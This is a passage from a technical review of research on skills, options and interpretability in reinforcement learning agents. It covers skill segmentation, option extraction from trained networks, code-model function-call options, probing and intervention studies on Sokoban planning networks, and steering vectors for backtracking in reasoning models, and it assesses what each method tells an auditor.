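| Stone pickaxe, varying order | 56% | 29% | 7 | 47 |
| Mixed goals | 53% | 41% | 5 | 13 |
| Minecraft, 14 labels | 33% | 8% | 151 | 500 |
| Minecraft, 44 labels | 12% | 7% | 293 | 500 |

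HiSD outperformed the other methods on every task except the easiest, even though those methods were given the recorded actions and the correct order of subtasks. HiSD had to be given the maximum number of skills, and a wrong number could worsen its results. In a single-run check on the fixed-order pickaxe task, the average overlap was 0.78 with the correct five skills, 0.47 with six and 0.76 with seven.

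The trees are less dependable than the segments. In the fixed-order task, every recording should have the same tree, but HiSD produced 36 different ones. Harvey and colleagues show one of these beside the correct, flatter tree and call theirs "more informative". This is a visual judgement, and the number of different trees suggests that the extra structure came from inconsistent segmentation. In Minecraft, HiSD produced a different tree for every recording. With 14 labels, these trees averaged 84 nodes, compared with 21 for trees built from the labels. Harvey and colleagues attribute this to Sequitur's inability to tolerate noise.

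HiSD outputs skill numbers, and names like "wood" come from matching those numbers to the labels. For unlabelled video, a person would have to watch the segments and name them.

### Learned start and stop conditions

Harvey and colleagues then turned the segments into options. For each skill they trained a network to copy the recorded actions, one classifier to recognise where the skill can start, and another to recognise where it should stop. They report how well the classifiers worked, which few papers on learned options do:

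| F1 score | Start | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax, HiSD's skills | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Craftax, skills from the labels | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Minecraft, HiSD's skills | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Minecraft, skills from the labels | 0.59 | 0.09 |

The stop classifiers did about equally badly on skills taken from the labels, so better segmentation would not have fixed them. In Minecraft, on average across HiSD's skills, only about 3 per cent of the moments the classifiers marked as endings were actual endings. Their overall accuracy was still 96.5 per cent, because endings are so rare that predicting "not yet" is nearly always correct. That accuracy figure alone would badly mislead an auditor. Harvey and colleagues dropped the stop classifiers in Minecraft and let each skill run for up to 64 steps, so these options end at a time limit, as DIAYN's skills do.

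Even the better start scores measure only how well the classifier learned where skills began in the recordings, which is not necessarily where the copied policy would succeed.

The options helped an agent learn a new Craftax task, making a wooden pickaxe. An agent with the full hierarchy came close to the maximum reward within about 30,000 steps, while an agent with only primitive actions failed. This is transfer to part of a familiar task, since making a stone pickaxe already requires making a wooden one.

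The final results make it less clear how much the grammar itself helps. When the option policies learned from all 500 recordings, agents with the hierarchy and agents with only the separate skills both had a final score of 0.97 out of 1. With 200 recordings, agents with the separate skills scored 0.84 and agents with the hierarchy scored 0.11, probably because errors in one skill carry over into the next when a unit runs several in a row. In Minecraft, an agent with HiSD's hierarchy collected a log half the time, while agents with options built from the labels always did.

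### Subgoals defined by a few features

HiSD's options lacked a usable condition for stopping. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) build each option around such a condition. They argue that many earlier methods define success as recreating an entire state, so a skill for grasping a cup also depends on the position of everything else on the table. Their agent keeps only the features that made a state interesting.

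A network estimates how novel each state is. When novelty rises sharply, the agent divides the image into patches and identifies which ones caused the rise. In the two simpler test games, it does this by replacing one patch at a time with the corresponding patch from a low-novelty moment in the same episode. Suppose the new state has a novelty of 0.9. Undoing the change to the key lowers this to 0.3, while undoing a change elsewhere lowers it only to 0.88. The method's threshold is a drop of 0.1, so the new subgoal includes the key but not the other patch. The option stops and earns its reward when the selected patches match the stored image closely enough.

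Bagaria and colleagues tested their agent on a game of rooms and keys, a taxi game, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, with five runs each. They compared it with two flat agents and with Pixel Equality, a hierarchical agent whose subgoals required the whole image to match. Their agent had the best final score in all three games.

An agent that reaches its subgoals more easily also explores more, so it may find better subgoals. To rule this out, Bagaria and colleagues gave both hierarchical agents the same fixed set of novel states from Montezuma's Revenge. Their agent scored about 1,100 points, while Pixel Equality scored zero. This is good evidence that the form of the subgoal matters. But Pixel Equality requires a nearly exact match across the whole screen, so a moving enemy or a changed score could prevent one. A looser whole-image test might have done better.

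They also measured how widely the subgoals applied. In Montezuma's Revenge, the median subgoal condition was met in about 71 states. This count doesn't show how reliably the option's policy can meet that condition from unfamiliar places.

Bagaria and colleagues interpret the subgoals from example pictures. They describe one as the agent preparing to kill a skull with a sword, but its condition contains only image patches. Another depends only on the player's position on the screen and is met in several rooms with different layouts, so a name taken from the first room would be wrong in the others. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that some subgoals track things the agent can't control, such as moving enemies.

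An auditor can inspect this kind of termination condition directly, since it consists of a stored image, some boxes and a threshold, but the route to the subgoal remains hidden in a network that all the options share. The auditor would also have many options to inspect, because the agent had accumulated around 200 in Montezuma's Revenge by the time growth levelled off.

### Whether people understand the agents better

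None of these three papers tested its skills on people. A brief literature search also found no study that showed people a hierarchical agent's own learned skills and measured whether this helped them predict or correct the agent. The closest studies used other kinds of systems.

In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) extract descriptions of what an agent can do, in terms a user supplies. One description is that a player next to a living monster can defeat it. To test the descriptions, 43 people read six of them for a game based on Zelda, while 41 others read descriptions of the keystrokes. For each of five pairs of pictures, everyone then chose which of five sequences would lead from the first picture to the second.

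The group with the capability descriptions answered all five questions significantly faster. It also gave more correct answers, though Verma and colleagues report significance tests only for time. The two groups chose from different answer options, and keystroke sequences probably take longer to read than capability sequences. The questions also tested whether people could plan with the descriptions, which is easier than predicting what an agent will do on its own. The agents used hand-written policies or search, so they had no learned skills that could differ from their descriptions.

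In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022), which had 15 participants per condition, people who saw the subgoal behind each recommendation avoided more of the system's bad suggestions than people who saw only the recommendation. This suggests that subgoals can help people catch a bad choice. But a person carried out the actions, so the study didn't test whether subgoals help people catch a faulty skill pursuing a sensible subgoal.

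*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction directly, using a robot that talks with groups. The robot's hierarchical version decides in stages, for example whether to address one person or everyone and then whether to ask a question, while its flat version decides all at once. These stages are parts of one decision, not skills that run over time. Twenty people watched short clips with explanations derived from each version. In 80 side-by-side comparisons, they chose the hierarchical explanation 45 times and the flat one 23 times, with 7 ties and 5 rejections of both.

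The participants also had to predict whom the robot would address and what kind of remark it would make. Although they preferred the hierarchical explanations, they predicted about equally well with hierarchical explanations, flat explanations or none. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because several replies were often reasonable. With only 40 predictions for each kind of explanation, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

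## Extracting subroutines from agents trained without them

HiSD, SkillTree and the other methods in the previous section are designed to learn skills. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning have no list of subroutines to inspect. Some researchers try to extract reusable pieces from these agents after training. The pieces can help a new agent learn, but an auditor of the original agent also needs to know whether that agent used them as units.

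### A network as a tree of yes-or-no tests

*Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (Alikhasi and Lelis, 2024) starts from small networks that have each already learned one task. Its method, Dec-Options, works on networks of ReLU neurons, a standard type. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

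Once the on-or-off state of every neuron is known, the network's action scores are linear functions of its input. The network can therefore be rewritten as a tree that computes exactly the same policy. Each branching point tests whether one neuron is on, and each leaf holds the linear formulas for the resulting combination of states.

Each subtree is also a policy, one that takes the answers above it for granted. In effect, it is the original network with some neurons locked on or off. In a network with one hidden layer of d neurons, i locked neurons can be chosen in C(d, i) ways and locked in 2ⁱ ways, so the number of sub-policies is

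Σ C(d, i) × 2ⁱ = 3ᵈ, summing over i from 0 to d.

A network with d hidden neurons has 3ᵈ sub-policies because each neuron can be free, locked on or locked off. Two neurons give nine sub-policies: the original network, four with one neuron locked and four with both locked. The networks in the experiments had six hidden neurons and so 729 sub-policies each. Fifty neurons would give about 7 × 10²³.

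A locked network can behave differently from the original. In the paper's two-neuron example, the output neuron multiplies the first hidden neuron's output by −1 and the second's by 1, adds 1, and converts the result into the probability of one of two actions. Suppose the first neuron outputs 3 in some state and the second is off. The result is −2, which gives a probability of 0.12. With the first neuron locked off, the result is 1 and the probability is 0.73, so the sub-policy prefers the opposite action. The sub-policy is certain to match the original only in states where the locked neurons would have had those settings anyway.

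### From sub-policies to options

A sub-policy picks one action at a time. To make it last longer, Dec-Options wraps it in a loop that runs for a fixed number of steps, taking the most probable action at each step. The method tries every loop length up to that of the longest recorded solution. If that solution had 20 steps, the 729 sub-policies from one six-neuron network would yield 729 × 20 = 14,580 candidate options.

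In Alikhasi and Lelis's method, every option can start in any state, and it stops when its loop runs out, regardless of the state. The data determine only which loop lengths are kept, although Alikhasi and Lelis write that the method learns from data when an option should start and stop.

### Choosing options with the Levin loss

Dec-Options chooses among thousands of candidates using the Levin loss, which estimates how long an agent choosing at random would take to reproduce a known solution. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) explains where this kind of loss comes from. Levin tree search has a guaranteed limit on how many states it expands before reaching a goal. The limit depends on the policy guiding the search, so the policy can be trained by minimising the limit.

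If the agent picks uniformly among its actions and options, the loss for a solution of T steps is

T × (number of actions + number of options)ᴹ

where M is the smallest number of decisions that reproduces the solution. Adding an option makes every decision harder, because there is one more alternative, but it may also reduce the number of decisions. For an eight-step solution and four primitive actions:

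| Options added | Choices per decision | Decisions | Levin loss (expected steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 524,288 |
| One that never helps | 5 | 8 | 3,125,000 |
| One that covers four steps, used twice | 5 | 2 | 200 |
| One that replays the whole solution | 5 | 1 | 40 |
| One that covers two steps, used once | 5 | 7 | 625,000 |
| Two that each cover a different pair of steps | 6 | 6 | 373,248 |

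A useless option makes the search about six times longer, so the loss keeps the set of options small. But an option that replays the whole solution scores best, because the Levin loss ignores the space needed to store an option. LOVE had the same problem with description length. Alikhasi and Lelis address it by scoring each candidate on solutions to tasks other than the one its network learned, where an option that only replays its own task's solution will rarely help.

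Finding the best subset of options is computationally intractable in general, so Dec-Options adds options one at a time. At each step it adds the option that lowers the loss most, and it stops when no single addition lowers the loss. In the last two rows of the table, either short option alone raises the loss above 524,288, but the two together lower it, so this search would reject both. An option's absence from the final set is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

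### The grid-world experiments

Alikhasi and Lelis tested whether options extracted from easy tasks would help with harder ones. In MiniGrid, the agent sees a 5 × 5 area in front of it and can turn left, turn right or move forward. The source tasks were three 9 × 9 grids with one wall. The new tasks were three versions of a 19 × 19 Four Rooms grid, with the goal in the agent's own room, a neighbouring room or a room further away.

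The second environment, ComboGrid, makes exploration difficult by requiring a code of four actions for every move to a neighbouring cell. The three actions are numbered 0 to 2, and the code for moving down is 0, 2, 2, 1. A wrong code leaves the agent where it was. The source tasks differed in their start and goal positions, and in the new tasks the agent had to collect four markers.

The baselines included standard agents without options, several ways of transferring old networks, and methods such as option-critic that learn options during the new task. Two baselines reused the old policies whole. One added each policy as an extra action, and the other wrapped the policies in loops and applied the same selection procedure as Dec-Options.

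In the easiest Four Rooms task, Dec-Options and both versions with complete policies did well, but only Dec-Options learned an optimal policy in the hardest. In one example, its options reduced the number of decisions from 39 to 10. In ComboGrid, complete policies in loops learned about as fast as Dec-Options on the 4 × 4 grid, but Dec-Options learned faster than every other method on the 6 × 6 grid.

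Alikhasi and Lelis ran 30 trials of each method and discarded the worst 20 per cent of each method's trials before averaging. A method that failed in one run out of six could therefore still look perfectly reliable, which is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know how often the options fail.

ComboGrid also allows a rare check on option boundaries, because each move in the environment requires a four-action code. In the 3 × 3 grid, the extracted options almost matched the codes, although one covered only part of the code for moving left. In the 4 × 4 grid, one option was shorter than a code. Calling it twice could move the agent up, but it could also finish a move to the left. In the 5 × 5 grid, an option nearly completed two upward moves, and in the 6 × 6 grid, one moved the agent left twice. The codes were the same in every grid, so the differences in boundaries must come from the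 trained networks, the recorded solutions or the selection. An auditor who assumed that the options matched the agent's own units would therefore identify different units in different grids.

### Smaller sets of pieces

Listing all 3ᵈ sub-policies is impossible for a network of ordinary size. Some newer methods avoid this by looking for only a few pieces from the start, though they define a piece differently.

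*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) approximates a trained policy with a small set of linear ones. Each linear policy has a reference point and controls the agent in the region around that point. Three linear policies were enough for a successful run in MountainCarContinuous, where a weak car has to reverse up the left-hand hill to gain enough momentum to climb the right-hand one.

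These short formulas do not match the two phases a person would name, backing up and accelerating. One of them sets the force to −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567, where x is position and v is velocity. At its reference position of x = −0.573, the force is −0.51 (to the left) for a car at rest and 0.29 (to the right) for a car already moving right at 0.02, so the same formula covers part of each phase.

The number of regions also depends on the minimum distance the method requires between reference points. In another environment, the method found nine regions with a minimum of 0.3 and three with a minimum of 0.6. Both sets behaved much like the original policy, so neither number can be read as the number of subroutines in the agent.

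Another way to avoid the enumeration is to change the training. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) encourages a policy network to develop sparse, local connections, then uses an algorithm to find groups of connected neurons. This method looks for parts in the network itself, but it does not help with an agent already trained in the usual way.

Extraction does not even require a trained network. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* fits options to recorded solutions, as LOVE does. In one experiment, it learned options from 99 small tasks, using one solution per task produced by policy iteration, a classical planning algorithm. Options found this way describe regularities in good solutions, since there was no learned agent to extract them from.

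### Mining function calls from a code model

In a larger test, *Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter language model to write code using twelve largely unfamiliar Python libraries. The primitive actions are tokens, the short pieces of text the model generates one at a time, and an option is a chain of calls to a library's functions. One option, for example, reads a table from a file, filters its rows and collects the result.

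The base training method, GRPO, samples a group of programs for each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Kadam's version has three phases, with tasks that need one function call, then two to four calls, then a complete program.

The candidate options come from the library's source code, before any training. An algorithm lists chains of two to four functions in which each function's output has a type that the next one accepts, and merges similar chains. After each phase, the trained model's own programs decide which options to keep:

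1. The model writes ten programs for every task.
2. The method keeps programs with a reward of at least 0.7.
3. It reduces each program to its sequence of library calls and extracts every consecutive run of two to four calls.
4. It keeps runs that occur at least five times across different tasks.
5. It groups similar runs and makes one option from each group.

Across the twelve libraries, the source code supplied 2,799 candidate chains, of which 533 (19 per cent) survived. Each surviving chain becomes an option, an extra entry in the model's vocabulary for the next phase. When the model selects an option, the system blocks any text that would call the wrong function next. The option ends when its last function call is complete.

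The thresholds are less strict than they sound, because a program that returns a value of the right type scores 0.7 for execution even if it fails the tests. Only a program that passes the tests scores 1. Chains from incorrect programs can therefore count towards an option. Elsewhere, Kadam describes 0.7 as the share of relevant tasks on which the model can use the chain, which would be a different standard.

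Frequency alone can't determine the boundaries either. If "read, filter, collect" occurs in five tasks, then "read, filter" and "filter, collect" occur in at least those five. All three chains pass the threshold, so which one becomes the option depends on the merging rules.

The finished system solved more tasks with shorter programs:

| Training | Tasks solved on one attempt | Average length of correct programs, in tokens |
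|---|---|---|
| No options, no phases | 52.7% | 71.3 |
| Phases only | 55.4% | 66.8 |
| Options only | 58.1% | 58.7 |
| Both | 61.4% | 52.0 |

The 8.7-point difference between the first and last rows overstates the effect of the options, because the first model received no reward for code quality or for agreement between its samples. The second and last models had the same reward schedule, and comparing them suggests that the options added 6.0 points and made the code 22 per cent shorter. Limiting training to single-call tasks reduced the final score to 53.9 per cent, and leaving out only the complete programs reduced it to 58.6.

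The improvement also appeared on tasks from outside Kadam's pipeline. On 132 tasks adapted from the libraries' official tutorials and scored against the output of the tutorials' own code, the full system solved 51.8 per cent, compared with 43.6 per cent for the model without options or phases. The options helped least in the library where the fewest functions fit together. Only 24 chains were kept for that library, and the full system's advantage was 0.7 points.

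Kadam also tested whether what the system had learned in one data-processing library would transfer to another. All six pairings improved on training from scratch by 0.7 to 1.6 points, which is small given that results varied by up to 1.2 points between training runs. An option consists of particular functions from one library, so the benefit may well come from the model's weights rather than any reusable chain.

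### Whether the original agent used the pieces

Kadam's comparison model had no options, yet 25 per cent of the library calls in its correct programs fell inside the chains that Option-GRPO had kept. This overlap does not by itself show that the model had learned the same units. A program has to read a table before it can filter it, so any competent programmer would often produce the same chain. Similarly, every agent that leaves a room in Four Rooms goes through a door.

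The figure was 56 per cent in the full system. Part of that increase follows from the design, because an active option blocks calls to other functions on its main chain. Kadam reports that the options in three libraries matched the standard patterns in the official tutorials, and takes this as confirmation that the method found the intended structure. The method did find it, but the structure comes from the library, and an algorithm can list the chains from the source code before training. The match is therefore little evidence of what the model learned in training. The selection step is more informative about the model, since it shows which of the possible chains the model writes.

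Dec-Options extracts options from the agent's own weights. Alikhasi and Lelis's experiments support the claim that a search through altered copies of a trained network can find options that help in related tasks. This is weaker than their conclusion that options can "occur naturally" in trained networks.

The search is large enough that some sub-policies could match useful behavior by chance. Three actions give 3⁴ = 81 possible four-action sequences, so if the 729 sub-policies of one network behaved like random sequences, about nine would reproduce any given four-action sequence by luck. The sub-policies are not random, and a chosen option has to help with tasks its network never learned. But the same few sequences recur in small grids, so a lucky match in one task may well be useful in another.

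A suitable control would apply the same selection to an equally large pool of arbitrary policies. Alikhasi and Lelis found that Dec-Options did better than random options in ComboGrid, but they drew only four random sequences of six actions and added them without selecting the useful ones. They could feasibly have run the selection on all such sequences, since there are only 3⁶ = 729, as many as the sub-policies of one network. The comparison with complete policies has a related weakness, because breaking up a network multiplies the number of candidates by 729, which alone could explain some of the advantage.

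Useful parts can come even from networks that have learned nothing. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* describes methods that keep a network's weights random and learn only a mask for each task, which switches parts of the network on or off. Alikhasi and Lelis included this approach in their comparison, and it performed well in the easiest Four Rooms task. Finding a useful part in a network therefore does not prove that the network had learned it. The result does not mean that Dec-Options would work on random networks, because training a mask is a more powerful search than picking from 729 settings.

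The structure of the original agents also gives reason to doubt that they ran these options. An agent that commits to an option has to remember which option it is running, but the networks that Alikhasi and Lelis decomposed have no memory and choose each action from the current observation alone. In ComboGrid, the observation includes the recent key presses, which show how far through a code the agent is. MiniGrid observations don't include even this record of recent actions. The commitment to continue for several steps comes from the loop that Dec-Options adds afterwards.

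The original agent might still have used the same computation for several steps in a row. This would be easy to check in a six-neuron network by recording which neurons are on at each step of a solution. If the locked neurons stayed at their locked settings throughout some stretch, the sub-policy would be exactly what the network computed there. If those settings never occurred together, the agent would never have run the sub-policy. Alikhasi and Lelis do not report such a check, and selection by the Levin loss does not depend on whether the agent ever ran the sub-policy.

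Evidence from other networks gives some reason to expect that these agents will often lack a single reusable part for each behaviour. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used masks to find the weights responsible for particular functions, and found that common networks fail to reuse the same weights when a function is needed again. An agent could therefore turn corners in the same way in two tasks while relying on different weights in each. A subroutine extracted from one task would work in the other, but editing the weights it came from would change only one of the two behaviours.

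Better performance in a new task does not show that the new agent benefits from multi-step subroutines. Liu and Jing found that extra options helped option-critic agents even when every option had to stop after one step.

The new agent is easier to audit because the extracted options are separate parts with known policies and fixed lengths. If every neuron in a sub-policy is locked, its behaviour is fully described by one linear formula for each action. An auditor would still have to work out where each option is safe to start, since Dec-Options lets options start anywhere. The new agent's high-level policy is also another neural network. In MiniGrid it had three hidden layers of 50 neurons, far more than the six neurons of the networks that supplied the options.

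## Probes and interventions inside trained networks

Alikhasi and Lelis could list every sub-policy in a six-neuron network, but they did not check whether the original agent ever ran the ones they extracted. That would require looking at the network's activations, the numbers its neurons output, while the agent acts. Larger networks have too many neurons to inspect one by one, so researchers mostly use probes, which read a quantity from the activations, and interventions, which change the activations to see how behaviour responds.

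### What a probe leaves open

Most probes are linear. For each possible answer, such as "left" or "right", a linear probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the products. It predicts the answer with the highest total. Researchers train the weights on activations for which they know the right answer, then test the probe on new ones.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that probes can recover subgoals from the activations of a frozen sequence model. But the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the answer, so researchers compare it with a second probe that is given only the network's input. Even if the network computed the answer, the rest of the network may never use it.

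Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a clear case of unused information in language models that complete rhyming couplets. They trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from activations at the line break, before the model wrote that line. The probes worked well in the largest model tested from each of three families (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B). Ma and Rui then replaced these activations with activations from a first line that had a different rhyme. Gemma switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples, while the other two models almost never did and still relied on the rhyming word in the first line. The test used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models was large.

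This kind of intervention is called patching. Two other common kinds are ablation, which sets activations to zero or to an average value, and steering, which adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to them. Ablation mostly shows whether the network needs those activations. Patching and steering let the experimenter predict a particular new behaviour, such as a switch to a chosen rhyme, and the intervention test for a subroutine requires such a prediction.

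### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Some of the most detailed work of this kind is on networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The agent cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The networks learned by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. They are recurrent, so they carry information from one move to the next. Each has three layers that run three times per move, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

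Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used 32 activations from one square and had five possible answers (the four directions and "never"), so it had only 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Adding activations from the neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores the plan for each square at that square.

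Bush and colleagues also gave the agent extra time to compute before acting by making it stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. During these episodes, the probes' predictions moved closer to what the agent eventually did.

To test whether the agent used this information, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the weights for the desired direction at the start of the long route. Adding these weights necessarily raises the probe's score, so only the agent's behaviour counts as evidence. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels. When the choice concerned a box's route, the intervention succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of levels.

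Interventions with random vectors of similar size succeeded 28 to 34 per cent of the time for the agent's route and 4 to 32 per cent for the box's, and results varied widely from vector to vector. Disruption alone therefore explains some of the successes, but far from all of them. The 200 levels of each type were also rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a separately trained network of the same design, using difficult standard levels and trying to change individual moves. The first column of results gives the probe's F1 score out of 100. The second gives the share of interventions that had the intended effect, and the third gives the success rate when it is enough for any of the available alternatives to work.

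| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked, average | Interventions that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box from each square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probes for the agent's direction and for the next box were fairly accurate, but interventions based on them rarely worked. The next-box result matters most here because the next box is the closest thing in the table to a record of which subroutine is running.

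### Channels that store future moves

Probes combine many activations, including some that only correlate with the right answer. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) instead inspected the activations directly, going through all 96 of the network's channels by hand. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. They found that many channels store future moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will later move right.

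They classed 59 channels as path channels: 20 for box movements, 10 for agent movements and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight hold the agent's next action, eight mainly mark targets, boxes or the agent, and 21 have no clear label. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later moves. This lets the network store two plans for one square, for instance when one box has to cross it going right and another has to cross it later going down.

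To see which channels carry the plan from one move to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues set the stored values in a group of channels to zero and let the network recompute them from its current input. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5 per cent when they did it to the other 37. Because the groups differ in size, they also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share fell by 41.3 per cent.

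The 37 other channels can still be important, even though ablating them had a small effect. They include the channels for the next action, and editing those redirected the agent about 99 per cent of the time. The network can recompute the next action at every move, so it loses little when the old value disappears. The ablation therefore measures what the network needs to remember rather than how important each channel is. It also treated the 37 as one group, so it doesn't show how much of the 10.5 per cent came from the 21 channels that nobody could label.

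In a further test on 10,000 moves, the researchers edited channels according to their labels to change the agent's next move. Editing the box and agent movement channels together worked in 88.1 per cent of cases, compared with 53.2 per cent for the agent channels alone. The agent channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, but the test also included moves when it was.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes had found a "predictive, not causal representation". This fits the agent's movements, for which probe-based edits had worked in only 20.7 per cent of cases. But for box movements the improvement was small, from 82.5 to 86.3 per cent, and within the margin of error.

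### How the network builds and prunes a path

Because the channels have readable meanings, the weights between them are readable too. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a procedure with five parts:

1. Kernels that respond to boxes, targets and the agent activate path channels at a few nearby squares.
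2. Extension kernels lengthen these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Turning kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker, so a path normally goes straight until something blocks it.
4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the path and weaken it, which gives another route a chance to grow.
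5. When short-term channels for different directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the others and the strongest wins.

In an idealised corridor of eight squares, paths growing from both ends would meet after four rounds.

The researchers tested the pruning step on 512 levels. They looked for moments when part of a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value, and made that value positive. In long-term channels, this prevented the weakening 85.1 per cent of the time. In short-term channels the figure was 48.9 per cent, perhaps because negative values there also help to settle competition between directions. The test measured whether another activation changed, not whether the agent moved differently. In one level they examined closely, the network's plan ran straight through a wall after this change.

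Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the network would sometimes choose a longer route, as it should if the first path to connect wins. They wrote two unfinished paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer path. When they left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, it chose the short one. They used a single hand-built level, but the first result is the opposite of what a general preference for short routes would produce.

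The account also explained why the network, which was trained on 10 × 10 grids, failed on much larger ones, where its paths faded before they connected. Multiplying the kernels that update the network's memory by 1.2 raised the largest size at which it could solve a zigzag level from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, although the explanation suggests those are the ones that matter. The result is also sensitive to the factor. The paper's main text gives 1.4 for a 40 × 40 level, but its appendix attributes the success to 1.2 and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

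Four other training runs produced similar networks. An automatic labelling method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four had extension kernels, and most had the pattern of competing directions. This replication compared labels and weights but did not repeat the interventions, so it is stronger evidence that the structure is common than that the exact success rates would hold in other networks.

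### Whether the path builder is a subroutine

The extension kernels are reused computation, since the same kernel works at every square of every level and changing it changes every path. But a kernel runs several times before each move, whether the agent is pushing a box or walking to one, so the sequence of moves doesn't show where it starts or ends. It is more like the search procedure inside a planning program than a behavioural subroutine such as "go to the door".

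The paths that the kernels build look more like options. For a given box, the path channels specify a direction at each square along a route that ends at a target, which amounts to a policy with a termination condition. However, the network builds each path for one level and erases it square by square as the agent follows it, so the path can't be reused in the next level.

The agent does not seem to commit to a path either. In their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the network towards worse plans, but once they stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. Bush and colleagues likewise had to block the short route again at every step. Commitment to a path would have been one sign of options, but its apparent lack does not rule them out, because an agent that interrupts its options would also behave this way.

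A subroutine such as "take this box to its target" would also need something that chooses the box. Interventions on the next-box probe had little effect, and the later paper acknowledges that it can't explain how the network switches between boxes. The agent sometimes makes a few moves for one box and a few for another, then returns to the first. It may have a high-level policy that nobody has found, or the order may emerge from the competition between paths.

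The path channels are still useful to an auditor. The box-direction probe could predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy, so an auditor could check a plan before the agent carries it out. But each check would cover only one plan and reveal little about the plan the same kernels will build in another level. Even small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change which plan the network chooses.

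### Steering a language model to backtrack

Reasoning behaviour in language models is a better candidate for a subroutine because it has a visible beginning. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and partway through it may write "Wait", abandon its approach and try another. This behaviour, called backtracking, lasts for several words or sentences and recurs across very different problems.

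Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for a way to turn it up and down. They collected reasoning on 500 tasks in ten categories and had another language model, GPT-4o, mark the passages where backtracking occurred. They then averaged the activations around those passages and subtracted the average over all the text:

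v = mean activation around backtracking − mean activation overall

The result is a steering vector. On 50 new tasks, adding it made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

The three models in this experiment, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, had learned by imitation. DeepSeek trained its large model R1 partly by reinforcement learning, then trained these smaller models to reproduce R1's reasoning, a process called distillation.

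Venhoff and colleagues averaged activations from just before a backtracking passage and from its beginning, so their vector mixes what triggers backtracking with what the model does once it has started. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, separated the two by using only activations from before the passage. In 300 reasoning traces from the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, they found that the best vectors came from 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, a window that usually covered the start of the previous sentence.

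They then gave the same traces to the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had not received the reasoning training, and computed a vector from its activations. This vector was similar to the reasoning model's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as much as adding its own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

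Several controls support this result. The vector did not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", and it increased backtracking much more than vectors from other kinds of reasoning steps. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, but the effect was smaller. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking mainly by counting "wait" and "hmm", and they studied only one pair of models.

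The vector was a poor probe for backtracking. It was present throughout the text, often where no backtracking followed, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. Intervening along the same direction still controlled backtracking, unlike in Sokoban, where some probes predicted behaviour that interventions based on them could not control. Ward and colleagues suggest that the vector is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

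### A trigger is not the routine it sets off

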